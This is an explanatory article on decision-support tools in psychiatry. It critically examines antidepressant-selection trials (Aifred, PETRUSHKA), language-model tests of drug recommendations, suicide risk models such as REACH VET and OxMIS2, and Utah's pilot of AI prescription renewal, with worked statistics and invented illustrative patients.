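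Only 27 of the clinicians recruited any patients. The researchers analysed the 61 patients who had at least two MADRS scores, and counted a final score below 11 as remission. With Aifred, 12 of 42 patients (28.6%) reached remission, compared with none of 19 in the control group. Scores fell by an average of 12.0 points with Aifred and 4.9 points without it, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

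The researchers used Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the groups did not really differ. The table shows the results of repeating the test with one or two remissions added to the control group.

| Remissions among the 19 control patients | Control remission rate | *p* (two-sided) |
|---|---|---|
| 0, as observed | 0% | 0.012 |
| 1 | 5% | 0.047 |
| 2 | 11% | 0.19 |

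One remission in the control group would have brought the p-value close to the usual 0.05 threshold, and two would have put it well above. The researchers would have expected about two, since around 10% of similar patients in earlier studies reached remission. At that rate, a group of 19 would have no remissions about one time in seven (0.9¹⁹ = 0.135). With two control remissions, the difference would still be 18 percentage points, so Aifred may well help, but the trial was too small to establish it. The test also treats the patients as independent, although several shared a clinician and may have had similar results for that reason.

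The trial stopped early because delays during the COVID-19 pandemic had left it short of money. This is less worrying than stopping because the results looked good, but it left the groups very unequal. Clinicians with Aifred had enrolled 53 patients, and the control clinicians had enrolled 21. Benrimoh and colleagues suggest that the Aifred clinicians may have been more motivated, which could also have led them to treat their patients more attentively.

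Aifred Health, the company behind the system, helped to fund, design and supervise the trial. Thirteen of the authors were its employees or shareholders, including David Benrimoh, who trained the clinicians in both groups and conducted the analysis. The raters who scored the MADRS did not know which group a patient was in, which protects the main outcome from the developers' bias. A second trial by people with no stake in the product is still needed, and the researchers themselves call for one. The review *Blocking the Reflection* describes the network as not yet in clinical use.

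### How PETRUSHKA includes the patient's preferences

For each drug, PETRUSHKA needs to estimate how many symptoms the patient will have after eight weeks, how likely the patient is to stop taking it, and how likely each side effect is. *Personalising Antidepressant Treatment for Unipolar Depression* (Ostinelli, Jaquiery and colleagues, 2025) combines two sources to make these estimates. English primary care records of 187,757 people taking fluoxetine show how patients with different characteristics fare on that drug in ordinary practice. Data from 130 randomised trials with about 40,000 participants show how 15 other antidepressants compare with fluoxetine.

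For symptoms, the calculation is a sum:

*predicted score on drug X* = *predicted score on fluoxetine* + *difference between X and fluoxetine*

The software estimates a patient's chance of stopping a drug by starting with their odds of stopping fluoxetine and multiplying by how much higher or lower the odds are for the other drug. If a patient has a 30% chance of stopping fluoxetine and the odds of stopping drug X are 0.8 times as high, their chance of stopping X is about 26%. For a patient with a 10% chance of stopping fluoxetine, the chance with X is about 8%. The software estimates side effects in the same way but starts from paroxetine.

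During the consultation, the clinician and patient each open PETRUSHKA on their own device. The clinician enters medical information and can remove unsuitable drugs. The patient chooses which side effects matter most. The software then turns every estimate into a value between 0 and 1, where higher is better, and adds them up. In simplified form, a drug's total is

*V* = ⅓*E* + ⅓*A* + ⅓(*w*₁*S*₁ + *w*₂*S*₂ + …)

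where *E* is the value for efficacy, *A* for the likelihood of staying on the drug, and each *S* for avoiding one side effect. The weights *w* come from the patient's answers and add up to 1. The table shows two made-up drugs.

| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Staying on the drug | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Avoiding weight gain | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Avoiding nausea | 0.90 | 0.40 |
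| Total if the patient minds only weight gain | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Total if the patient minds only nausea | 0.77 | 0.53 |

Two patients with identical symptoms would get opposite recommendations. But patients can only divide up the third assigned to side effects, not change its size, so someone who would accept almost any side effect for a better chance of recovery cannot enter that preference. The equal thirds are a value judgement by the developers that could not have come from data.

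The screen shows the three drugs with the highest totals. Up to five blue dots indicate how strongly PETRUSHKA recommends each one, and bars show the risk of the side effects the patient selected. A drug's name appears only after someone has chosen it, which may stop patients from rejecting a drug because of something they have heard about it. The whole process takes three minutes, according to the University of Oxford's *Digital tool that personalises antidepressant treatment significantly improves outcomes*.

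PETRUSHKA covers only the use of one antidepressant at a time, and it does not cover patients whose depression has resisted treatment. It also leaves out some side effects that matter to patients, such as emotional blunting (a dulling of all feelings).

### The PETRUSHKA trial

Andrea Cipriani, the Oxford psychiatrist who leads the project, and colleagues published the trial in JAMA in March 2026. They randomised 540 adults at 47 sites in Brazil, Canada and the UK to PETRUSHKA or usual care. The main outcome was whether patients stopped the prescribed antidepressant for any reason within eight weeks. In the PETRUSHKA group, 41 of 241 patients (17%) stopped, compared with 69 of 252 (27%) in the usual care group.

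The number needed to treat is the number of patients who must receive a treatment for one more of them to benefit. It is 1 divided by the difference between the groups:

1 / (0.274 − 0.170) = 1 / 0.104 ≈ 10

For every ten patients whose doctor uses PETRUSHKA, one more will still be taking the first drug after eight weeks. Given the size of the trial, the true figure could plausibly be from one in 6 to about one in 32. Even one in 32 would justify a three-minute procedure, if staying on the drug leads to recovery.

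It is less clear that PETRUSHKA reduces depressive symptoms more than usual care does. Depression scores did not differ significantly between the groups at eight weeks. At 24 weeks, the average PHQ-9 score was 7.1 with PETRUSHKA and 9.2 with usual care, but these averages cover only 129 patients in each group, fewer than half of those randomised. If patients who were doing badly dropped out more often from one group than the other, the comparison is misleading.

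The patients also knew whether PETRUSHKA had helped to choose their drug. Patients who know that a computer tool helped to tailor their treatment may give it longer to work and rate their own symptoms more favourably. Psychiatric News Alert's *Patients Are More Likely to Continue Antidepressants Chosen by a Decision-Support Tool* (2026) reports that assessors who did not know which group patients were in found no significant difference in symptoms at 8 or 24 weeks. The trial is therefore good evidence that PETRUSHKA keeps people on their first antidepressant, but much weaker evidence that it makes them less depressed.

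Stopping a drug can also be the right decision. According to Psychiatric Times' *Antidepressant Treatment Personalized by Preference, Not Pharmacogenomics* (2026), 15 patients in the PETRUSHKA group and 27 in usual care had switched to another antidepressant by week eight. Some of them may have switched because their doctor noticed that the first drug was not working.

Nearly all of the evidence comes from primary care, where 36 of 226 patients stopped their drug with PETRUSHKA and 66 of 234 without it. Subtracting these from the totals leaves 33 patients treated by psychiatrists, of whom 5 of 15 stopped with PETRUSHKA and 3 of 18 without it. These numbers are far too small to show that PETRUSHKA does harm in psychiatric clinics, but they don't support using it there. The researchers suggest that psychiatrists already know a wider range of antidepressants and tailor their choices better.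 A psychiatric service may benefit most from PETRUSHKA when the family doctors who refer patients to the service use it.

### Prediction, follow-up or preferences?

Each system bundles several things together, and each trial tested the bundle.

| | Aifred | AID-ME control group | PETRUSHKA | PETRUSHKA usual care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates for the individual patient | Yes | No | Yes | No |
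| Guideline advice | Algorithm at every visit | Training and a copy of the guidelines | No | Up to the clinician |
| Regular questionnaires sent to the clinician | Yes | Yes | Not part of the tool | Up to the clinician |
| Patient's preferences alter the ranking | No | No | Yes | Up to the clinician |

Structured follow-up could explain the result for Aifred. Clinicians in both groups received questionnaire scores, so the scores alone were clearly not enough, but only the Aifred clinicians had an algorithm that listed what to consider when a score had not improved. They opened it at about 70% to 80% of visits up to week eight. They opened the network's predictions at 67% of first visits and hardly ever after that, partly because the developers intended them for the start of treatment. If the network made the difference, it did so by influencing a single early choice, often in favour of escitalopram.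 Follow-up cannot explain the PETRUSHKA result in this way, because patients use that tool only once.

Better prediction seems less likely to explain PETRUSHKA's results than its large datasets suggest. Every drug's predicted symptom score starts from the same estimate for fluoxetine, so the 187,757 patient records mostly shift all the scores equally and do little to change their order. The odds ratios for stopping treatment and for side effects are the same for every patient, so if PETRUSHKA calculates that drug X causes less nausea than drug Y for one patient, it will do so for all of them, although the size of the gap varies. Much of the difference between patients' lists must therefore come from their own priorities, along with some variation in how well each drug works for people of different ages or with different symptoms.

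PETRUSHKA may have worked mainly by moving doctors away from their usual choice of drug. Mirtazapine, escitalopram and vortioxetine made up 81% of prescriptions in the PETRUSHKA group. In usual care, 52% of patients received sertraline, and citalopram and fluoxetine were the next most common. If this explanation is right, a printed card with three drug names might have achieved some of the same benefit, and a future trial should include one as a comparison.

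There is some evidence that the preferences mattered. In the PETRUSHKA group, 28 fewer patients stopped their medication than in usual care, and side effects account for 17 of that difference (22 patients stopped because of them, compared with 39 in usual care). This could be because patients received drugs whose side effects they minded less. But it could also be because mirtazapine, escitalopram and vortioxetine are easier to tolerate on average, or because patients who had taken part in the choice were more willing to put up with nausea for a few weeks.

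In HCPLive's *PETRUSHKA Tool Improves Antidepressant Continuation, With Andrea Cipriani, MD, PhD*, Cipriani acknowledges that the trial cannot separate these effects. The team is designing a double-blind trial to find out whether asking patients about their preferences produces the benefit. Gratzer (2026), a psychiatrist who reviews new research, reports that the researchers ruled out blinding in the first trial as unethical because they thought a sham version would have to recommend drugs at random. A sham version could instead rank the drugs by their average results, which would be no worse than ordinary practice.

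A factorial trial, which Cipriani also mentions, would give some patients individual predictions, some a ranking based on their preferences, some both and some neither. Researchers could partly blind it by asking all patients about side effects but using the answers from only half of them, without telling patients which half they are in. This would test whether using the answers makes a difference. To measure the effect of being asked, they would need another group who never see the questions, and they could not hide that from patients.

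Clinicians need not wait for more research before asking patients what they prefer. In the editorial accompanying the trial, psychiatrist Gregory Simon concluded that patient preference offers "important clinical benefit with little risk, cost, or treatment delay". Even without software, a psychiatrist can ask which side effects would make a patient stop taking a drug and choose among the suitable drugs accordingly.

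### When the first drug fails, or the illness is bipolar

Aifred's network cannot revise its estimates after a treatment has failed. *Precision medicine for depression* (Mulsant, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for deciding what to do next, developed with data from 1,307 US veterans whose depression had not responded to four weeks of treatment. Four factors distinguished patients with a 40% chance of responding by week 12 from those with an 11% chance: early improvement, better physical health, the availability of a genetic test result, and not having post-traumatic stress disorder. The tool marks 77% of these non-responders as candidates for a change, which is not very selective. A low chance of responding to the current drug does not show that another would work better, because the trial did not randomly assign patients to switch drugs or stay on the same one. Nobody has yet validated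 the tool on other patients.

The closest thing to a decision-support system for a patient like Joan is a language model that Perlis, Goldberg and colleagues tested in *Clinical decision support for bipolar depression using large language models* (2024). They wrote 50 cases of bipolar depression and asked three experts to rank the best and worst next drugs for each. They then gave GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, each case with an excerpt from a US treatment guideline. They ran each case 20 times, varying the patient's race and gender.

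With the guideline, the model's first choice matched the experts' in 50.8% of answers. Without it, the model matched them in 23.4%, almost the same as the 23.1% average for 27 community clinicians. In 12.0% of answers, the model with the guideline included at least one drug that an expert considered a poor choice or contraindicated. The clinicians included such a drug about twice as often, but the model's poor suggestions are still a real danger because prescribers sometimes follow wrong advice. The model matched the experts a little less often for Black women (48.4%) than for white men (53.2%) in otherwise identical cases.

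However, the experts hardly agreed with one another. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.10 to 0.22 across pairs of experts. A clinician who did not match their combined ranking may simply have followed a different school of thought.

A later study of the same approach makes this problem more obvious. Perlis, Verhaak and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical decision support for pharmacologic management of treatment-resistant depression*, gave 20 cases to Qwen 2.5, a small open model, again with a summary of guidelines. It matched the first choice of two experts in 35.6% of answers and never suggested a drug they had called poor or contraindicated. Community clinicians matched the two experts' first choice in 13.2% of answers, and a second group of experts matched it in 6.4%. If other experts score lower than community clinicians, the test mostly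 measures agreement with two particular people, and a high score is little reason to expect better outcomes for patients.

No study has yet shown that patients do better when a language model helps choose their drugs. The review *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings* found 14 studies of language models for clinical decision support in mental health, of which 13 used written cases and one was a simulated training exercise. One advantage of language models over Aifred and PETRUSHKA is that they accept free text. Joan's psychiatrist could add that Joan would rather have a tremor than gain weight. Perlis and colleagues suggest including such preferences but did not test this.

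### One consultation

Suppose Peter, a 58-year-old delivery driver, has moderately severe depression. His psychiatrist has asked about mania and found no sign of it. The psychiatrist uses a system like Aifred, which shows the following invented estimates for its top four treatments. The gap between them is realistic, since Aifred's best and worst treatments differed by an average of 10.8 percentage points per patient.

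The psychiatrist asks what would make Peter give up on a drug. He says he could not drive if it made him sleepy, and that he does not want to lose interest in sex, as he did when he took sertraline seven years ago. The psychiatrist also finds a letter from a heart clinic in Peter's record. It reports a prolonged QT interval, meaning that his heart takes too long to reset electrically after each beat. Escitalopram can lengthen this interval further and set off a dangerous heart rhythm. The network has no input for heart tracings, other medicines or past antidepressants.

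| Treatment | Estimated chance of remission | What the network does not know | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escitalopram | 50% | Prolonged QT interval | Ruled out |
| Sertraline | 46% | Stopped it before because of sexual side effects | Peter declines |
| Venlafaxine | 45% | Similar sexual side effects; his blood pressure is already high | Not preferred |
| Bupropion | 44% | Seldom causes sleepiness or sexual problems; no history of seizures or an eating disorder | Chosen |

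Peter's heart tracing makes escitalopram too risky, however high its estimated chance of remission. He is free to choose between sertraline and bupropion according to his preferences. By the network's estimates, his chance of remission is two percentage points lower with bupropion, a difference too small to outweigh a side effect that has already made him stop a drug once.

Peter's wish to avoid sleepiness and sexual problems would have changed PETRUSHKA's ranking. The psychiatrist would still have had to find the letter and remove escitalopram by hand. HCPLive's *PETRUSHKA Tool Improves Antidepressant Persistence in MDD, With Andrea Cipriani, MD, PhD* (2026) quotes Cipriani warning people "not to trust automatically any kind of tool", because its predictions may fail for patients unlike those in the original data.

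The psychiatrist writes in the record:

> Decision support ranked escitalopram first (50%) and bupropion fourth (44%). Escitalopram is unsuitable because the patient has a prolonged QT interval (see cardiology letter). Sertraline was stopped seven years ago because of loss of libido. The patient's priorities are staying alert for driving and preserving sexual function. The patient has no history of mania, seizures or eating disorder. We chose bupropion jointly. The patient will complete the PHQ-9 every two weeks, and we will review treatment at week 4.

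This takes a minute longer than writing "started bupropion". But if bupropion fails and another doctor opens the same list, escitalopram will still be at the top, and that doctor can read in the note why Peter must not take it.

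## Estimating suicide risk

Suicide is rare even in severe mental illness, so a model that predicts it has far fewer cases to learn from than one that predicts remission. In *Redevelopment and validation of clinical risk assessment models for suicide*, Yu, Sariaslan and colleagues (2026) followed 61,684 people in Sweden with bipolar disorder for a year after a contact with specialist care, and 357 (0.6%) died by suicide. A model can pick out people whose risk is well above average, but nearly all of those people would survive the year without extra help.

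A health service can reasonably use such a score to decide whom to ask about suicide or whom to phone, but it should never detain or discharge anyone because of the score alone.

### From a health record to a score

Yu and colleagues used the Swedish data to build OxMIS2, a pair of logistic regression models, one for bipolar disorder and one for schizophrenia and related disorders. Each uses about ten facts from health registers to estimate the chance of suicide within 12 months. In logistic regression, each fact multiplies the odds by a fixed amount. For bipolar disorder, a psychiatric admission in the past year multiplies the odds by 3.0, earlier self-harm by 2.5, being male by 2.3 and a parent's suicide by 2.1.

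Suppose a woman with none of these has a 0.2% chance of dying by suicide within a year (an invented starting point). An admission and earlier self-harm would together multiply her odds by about 7.4, raising her chance to 1.5%. When the researchers tested the models on Finnish patients, the AUC was 0.77 for bipolar disorder and 0.68 for schizophrenia and related disorders.

The registers contain nothing about what the patient says today. If Joan has never been admitted or harmed herself, she will get a low score even on the day she tells her psychiatrist she has a plan to end her life.

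### Why most alarms are false

In a hypothetical group of 100,000 patients, 100 will attempt suicide in the period a model covers. The model has a sensitivity of 80%, so it flags 80 of them. Its specificity, the share of patients who will not attempt suicide that it correctly leaves unflagged, is 95%, so it also flags 5% of the other 99,900, or 4,995 patients.

| | Will attempt suicide | Will not | Total |
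|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 4,995 | 5,075 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 94,905 | 94,925 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The positive predictive value is 80 / 5,075, or 1.6%. A flagged patient has 16 times the average risk, but there are 62 false alarms for every true one. Ten minutes' conversation between a clinician and each flagged patient would take about 850 hours in total, or between ten and eleven hours for each person who would otherwise have attempted suicide. A service might well think that worthwhile, but no service could justify detaining everyone on the list, because that would take away the liberty of 62 people for each one at real risk.

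Real models miss more people than the model in the example. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies covering 35 million records. In studies that followed groups of patients over time, models for suicide had an average sensitivity of 45% and a specificity of 95%. With those figures, the example model would miss 55 of the 100 patients, and its positive predictive value would fall to 0.9%.

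As with diagnoses, a positive prediction is more likely to be correct when the outcome is more common. For a model about as accurate as those in the review, Spittal and colleagues calculate a positive predictive value of 0.1% for suicide in the general population within a year, 17% for suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm, and 66% for repeated self-harm in the same group. But a hospital planning a discharge needs to know the risk over the next few days or weeks, when fewer of these events happen. After discharge from a psychiatric hospital, 6.5% of patients harm themselves within a year and 2.1% within four weeks, so the positive predictive value is much lower over four weeks.

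### Alerts during a visit: the Vanderbilt trial

A psychiatrist should ask about suicide whether or not a model flags a high risk. Neurologists often don't ask, although some of their patients, such as those with Huntington's disease, are at higher risk. In *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025) tested two kinds of alert in neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in the United States.

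When a patient checked in, a model estimated the chance of a suicide attempt within 30 days from diagnoses, medicines, earlier visits and demographic data. The estimate was 2% or higher in 596 of 7,732 visits (8%), and the software randomly assigned each of these visits to one of two alerts. In one group, a window popped up and interrupted the clinician. In the other, the words "elevated suicide risk score" appeared in the patient's summary panel, and the same window opened only if the clinician moved the pointer over them.

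| | Pop-up alert | Notice in the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 289 | 307 |
| Clinician decided to assess suicide risk | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) |
| Notes contain an assessment | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) |

The pop-up clearly got more attention than the notice in the panel. But in 58 of the 121 visits where clinicians chose to assess the patient, the notes contain no assessment. The clinicians may have done the assessment without recording it, or clicked the button and moved on. The trial also had no group without an alert. In the same clinics a year earlier, notes from 8% of visits by patients at similar risk contained an assessment, so the notice in the panel may have been no better than no alert.

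The trial could not show whether either alert prevents deaths. Nobody in either group had a recorded suicide attempt within 30 days, and Walsh and colleagues had not designed the trial to detect a difference in attempts or deaths. The model probably overestimated the risk in these clinics. Its average predicted risk was about 3.4%, which would mean roughly 19 attempts among the 561 patients, although other hospitals may have treated some attempts that Vanderbilt's records lack. *Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model* (Walsh, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) had already found that the model's performance varied between clinical settings and that its probabilities needed to be adjusted to local rates (recalibrated) before it was used in a new one.

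Pop-ups work because they interrupt clinicians, but the interruptions also tire them. After too many alerts that needed no action, clinicians start to dismiss them unread, which is known as alert fatigue. Even in this trial, where neurologists had helped to design the alert, 58% of pop-ups did not lead to a decision to assess the patient. According to *Estimates of Workload Associated With Suicide Risk Alerts*, the extra work depends on the threshold, on how a clinic handles repeated alerts for the same patient, and on how often the clinician already knew about the risk. A clinic can adjust all three. It could silence repeats for a month unless something in the record changes, and cancel the alert once somebody has documented an assessment. Raising the threshold also reduces interruptions, but misses more patients.

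In a psychiatric clinic, a pop-up showing a risk score adds little during the appointment, because the psychiatrist will ask about suicide anyway. The score is more useful between appointments, when nobody is asking the patient about it.

### Calling patients between visits: REACH VET

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has used a model in this way since 2017, in a programme called REACH VET. Every month, a logistic regression with 61 inputs scores the VA's patients and flags the 0.1% with the highest scores at each facility. A coordinator passes the names to the patients' clinicians, who review each patient's treatment and contact them. The clinicians may offer more frequent appointments or draw up a safety plan, which lists the patient's warning signs, ways of coping and people to call. In December 2018, staff tried to contact 86% of the flagged patients and reached 71% of those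 they tried.

McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, measured what happened to patients after the model flagged them. They compared four groups: flagged patients, patients just below the cut-off, and the people who would have been in each of these groups before the programme existed. A simple before-and-after comparison would have misled them, because the model flags people at a bad time and many then improve on their own.

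| Fall in the share of patients with a documented suicide attempt, six months before to six months after | Top 0.1% | Just below the cut-off | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With REACH VET | 10 points | 4 points | 6 points |
| Before REACH VET | 7 points | 3 points | 4 points |

The programme's apparent effect is the remaining gap of 2 percentage points. Adjusting for age and sex raises it to 5 points, and such a large change is a reason for caution about the effect's size. Flagged patients also had fewer psychiatric admissions and were 8 percentage points more likely to get a new safety plan. This evidence is encouraging, but the VA did not assign patients to the programme at random, and the groups' trends already differed slightly before it began.

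McCarthy and colleagues found no effect on deaths within six months. *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk* (Dent, Cooper and McCarthy, 2025) followed patients for longer and found no effect at 6, 12 or 24 months. At 24 months, the hazard ratio for suicide, where 1 means no difference, was 0.92 (95% confidence interval 0.68 to 1.24). The programme could therefore have prevented anywhere from none to almost a third of suicides among flagged patients. Dent and colleagues estimate that detecting a 10% reduction over a year would take about 1.4 million patients. They also suggest that outreach may work less well for those most likely to die, who are more often older men and use more lethal methods.

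Even a very effective programme could do little to reduce the VA's total number of suicides, because the model flags so few patients. Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025), in *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET*, applied the original model to five months of 2018. On average, 179 of 6.28 million patients died by suicide each month, and only 3.4 of those deaths (about 2%) were among the 6,276 people flagged. The positive predictive value was 0.05%, although a perfect list of the same length would have reached only 2.9%, since there were only 179 deaths.

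The model did better when Harris and colleagues counted suicide attempts as well as deaths. About 325 of the flagged patients, or one in 19, attempted suicide or died by it within the month. A phone call is a sensible response to that level of risk.

### Whom the VA's model overlooked

REACH VET's critics objected to how the model treated women. The Markup's *V.A. Uses a Suicide Prevention Algorithm To Decide Who Gets Extra Help* (2024) reported an investigation by the Fuller Project, a nonprofit newsroom, which found that the model favoured white men and gave extra weight to being "divorced and male" or "widowed and male" but to no comparable group of women. The model also ignored violence by a partner, as well as military sexual trauma, which about one in three women and one in 50 men report to the VA. Government Executive (2024) reported similar criticism from the charity Disabled American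 Veterans, which said that the model used retired servicemen as its baseline.

Matthew Miller, who directs suicide prevention at the VA, replied that the agency had considered sexual trauma but that it was not among the strongest predictors. Even if that is true, omitting it may leave women worse off. About 93% of the patients McCarthy and colleagues studied were men, so a factor that predicts suicide mainly in women hardly improves a model's overall accuracy, and developers who want a short list of inputs will drop it. It would be fairer to check the model's sensitivity separately for women and men.

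The VA introduced a new version of its model in 2025. According to *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025), the new version includes military sexual trauma and partner violence and no longer uses race or ethnicity. These changes address the main complaints, but they do not guarantee equal accuracy across racial and ethnic groups, since other inputs can carry some of the same information as race. The figures from Harris and colleagues describe the old model.

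### Asking a language model for a score

A logistic regression always gives the same score for the same inputs and ignores everything else in the record, but language models don't reliably do either. In *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026) asked four language models to score the risk that a patient would need hospital admission. They created 50 artificial patients, each described by 15 facts such as diagnosis, depression score, sleep and alcohol use. Then, five at a time, they added up to 50 facts with little or no medical relevance, such as eye colour, favourite season and whether the patient likes chocolate.

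They also worded the request in four ways: neutrally, as a logical calculation, with an emphasis on human consequences, and as a task for a clinical expert. They ran every combination five times, which produced 44,000 scores. For each patient and wording, they measured

*instability* = | *average score with the added facts* − *average score without them* |

Instability grew as facts were added in 10 of the 16 combinations of model and wording: all four wordings with GPT-4o mini, three with Llama 3.3, two with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and one with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Eight combinations met the stricter threshold the researchers set because they ran many tests. The paper's abstract overstates these results by describing the effect as present across all models and prompts. Asking for a logical calculation tended to make scores less stable, and the expert wording gave the most stable scores.

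The largest shift came with the first five irrelevant facts. Part of this shift is due to chance, because two averages of five runs will differ a little even if the description stays the same. Chance does not explain why instability kept growing in half of the combinations. The statistical tests show that scores changed, but not that they changed enough to alter a decision about admission. With Claude, some patients' scores changed dramatically and others' hardly at all, so some patients could be at risk even if the average shift were small.

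The models also gave reasons for their scores. One answer added 0.5 for having a driving licence, as a "potential barrier to accessing care", and another subtracted 0.5 for being bilingual. Panda and colleagues caution that such explanations may not reflect how the model produced the score. The explanations could still mislead a clinician because they sound medical.

A psychiatrist who sees only "risk: 35%" cannot tell whether the figure would have been 25% without some irrelevant detail, such as a mention of the patient's dog in the referral letter. Software could score the same record several times, rewording the request and removing irrelevant details, and show the range of scores. If the range includes the threshold for action, the score should not influence the decision. *Reliable Self-Harm Risk Screening via Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a related design, in which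 a language model hands off the cases it cannot settle confidently.

Having the language model search the notes is safer than having it produce the risk score. It could find a suicide attempt that appears only in an old letter and quote the sentence so that the psychiatrist can check it. A validated prediction model could then use the confirmed attempt as an input.

### Should services use risk scores at all?

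England's clinical guideline body, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), advised in 2022 against using risk tools to predict suicide after self-harm or to decide who should be treated or discharged. In 2025, NHS England's *Staying safe from suicide* extended this advice to all mental health care and called sorting patients into fixed risk levels "unacceptable". Suicidal impulses can change within minutes, and four in five people who die by suicide while in contact with mental health services were rated as low or no risk at their last contact.

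That last figure is weaker evidence against the ratings than it seems. Suppose services rate 97% of all patients as low or no risk, and 80% of suicides occur in that group. The remaining 3% of patients would then die by suicide at about eight times the rate of the others. The ratings would be informative, but "low risk" would still be a very poor reason to send somebody home.

Spittal and colleagues found that machine learning was no more accurate than the old questionnaires, and judged only 3 of the 53 studies to be at low risk of bias. They argue that a service that reserves intensive care for high scorers will give most of it to people who do not need it and withhold it from most of those who go on to die. They would offer every patient who has self-harmed an assessment of their needs, treatment for problems that can be changed, such as drinking or depression, and proper aftercare. Teismann,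 Janssen and Heering (*Suicide risk assessment*, 2026) add that clinical judgement does not predict suicide well enough either. Replacing the score with a psychiatrist's estimate of risk would therefore not solve the problem.

*Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention* (Seyedsalehi and Fazel, 2026) replies that the ban rests on very little evidence. The NICE review included two studies. Both compared predictions by different kinds of clinician, and neither tested whether using a tool changes patient outcomes. The committee relied mainly on its own experience. Its fear that services will use low scores to deny care is reasonable, but services also deny care without scores, and nobody has measured which happens more. The paper recommends that guidelines call for proper trials before tools are introduced.

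Researchers on both sides have a stake in the argument. Seena Fazel helped to develop the OxMIS models, and Nav Kapur and Keith Hawton, whose work underpins the NHS guidance, co-wrote the meta-analysis by Spittal and colleagues.

The two sides disagree less once the use of the score is specified, because false alarms matter a great deal if they lead to admission but much less if they lead to a phone call on top of normal care. Spittal and colleagues cite a simulation in which a programme of active contact was cost-effective even with a sensitivity of 17%, given 95% specificity. Yu and colleagues likewise propose OxMIS2 only for low-intensity help, such as closer follow-up and better safety planning. Critics can fairly ask why a clinic should not offer this help to everyone. A small psychiatric clinic probably should, but the VA has more than six million patients and has to prioritise, and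 a model is a better way to do that than choosing patients arbitrarily.

A trial now under way should help to settle whether this prevents harm. *Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial* (Stumbo, Hooker and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan to introduce a risk model in random order at mental health clinics in three US health systems and to measure suicide attempts.

### What the score may decide

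The results so far support using a score to add care, and leaving every decision that could remove care or liberty to people.

| Decision | Use of the score | What the clinician does |
|---|---|---|
| Whom to ask about suicide in a general clinic | A high score prompts the question | Asks, follows up vague answers and records them |
| Whom to call between visits | A high score puts the patient on the list | Reviews treatment, calls and agrees a safety plan |
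| Whether to offer treatment | Never a reason to refuse | Assesses what the patient needs |
| Whether to admit or detain | Not sufficient for either | Examines the patient and applies the legal criteria |
| Whether to discharge or space out visits | A low score does not count | Decides from the patient's present state and support |

The last row is meant to prevent false reassurance. In the illustrative example, unflagged patients had a risk of about one in 4,700, compared with one in 1,000 overall, but they still accounted for 20 of the 100 attempts. At the sensitivity Spittal and colleagues found, they would account for 55. A patient may also score low only because their record contains little information, for example if they have just moved to the area or have avoided doctors for years.

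Software should therefore not display low scores. This only partly solves the problem, because clinicians who get used to alerts may take the absence of one as good news, which is a form of automation bias. A clinic can counter this by reviewing every suicide attempt among its patients and telling staff how many involved patients the model had never flagged.

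## Renewing prescriptions in stages of decreasing review

In March 2026 Utah signed an agreement that lets an AI system renew some psychiatric prescriptions. A clinician will check every request at first, and later only a small sample. The system belongs to Legion Health, an online psychiatric clinic that has treated nearly 10,000 patients in Texas. Renewing a common antidepressant for a stable patient is one of the psychiatric tasks best suited to AI.

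Legion's pilot had not started by early December, so it has no public results or monthly reports. Constantin (2026) reported on 2 December in *Legion Health raises $17M to let AI renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah* that the company planned to launch the pilot by the end of the year. The closest evidence comes from Doctronic, whose AI has handled primary care renewals in Utah since January. Doctronic's 12-month term began in October 2025, three months before its launch. If Legion's term also runs from the signing, it has about three months left unless the state extends it.

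### One request

Suppose Peter, the delivery driver who chose bupropion with his psychiatrist, has been well for eight months and is running out of tablets. According to Hart's *Chatbots are now prescribing psychiatric drugs*, to renew his prescription he would have to pay $19 a month, agree to deal with an AI, prove his identity and photograph the label on his pill bottle. He would qualify only if his drug and dose had not changed recently and he had not been in a psychiatric hospital in the past year.

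The AI then asks Peter about his symptoms and side effects, and whether the drug still works. It also asks about suicidal thoughts, self-harm, severe reactions and pregnancy. If every answer falls within the limits, it sends a renewal at the same dose to the pharmacy. Some answers are hard stops, which means the AI must pass the case to a clinician. These include signs of suicidality or mania, pregnancy, severe side effects and a drug that has stopped working. Peter can ask for a human at any point, and the pharmacist can also send the request to a clinician.

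Patients must see a healthcare provider after ten refills or six months, whichever comes first. With monthly refills, the six-month limit always comes first.

Peter might not get this far, because the list of drugs seems to have shrunk. It had 15 in April, including bupropion, but Pennic (2026), in *Legion Health Raises $17M to Expand AI-Native Psychiatric Care and Northstar Platform*, names only five: fluoxetine, sertraline, escitalopram, venlafaxine and duloxetine. The agreement also excludes whole groups of decisions and drugs, which TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026) lists.

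| What the AI may not do | Why a clinician is needed |
|---|---|
| Diagnose, start a drug, change a dose or switch drugs | Each requires a new assessment |
| Renew controlled drugs, including benzodiazepines and many ADHD medicines | Risk of misuse and dependence |
| Renew antipsychotics | The illness is often more complex, and the drugs can harm physical health |
| Renew lithium, valproate, clozapine or any drug that needs laboratory or heart monitoring | The AI would need current test results |

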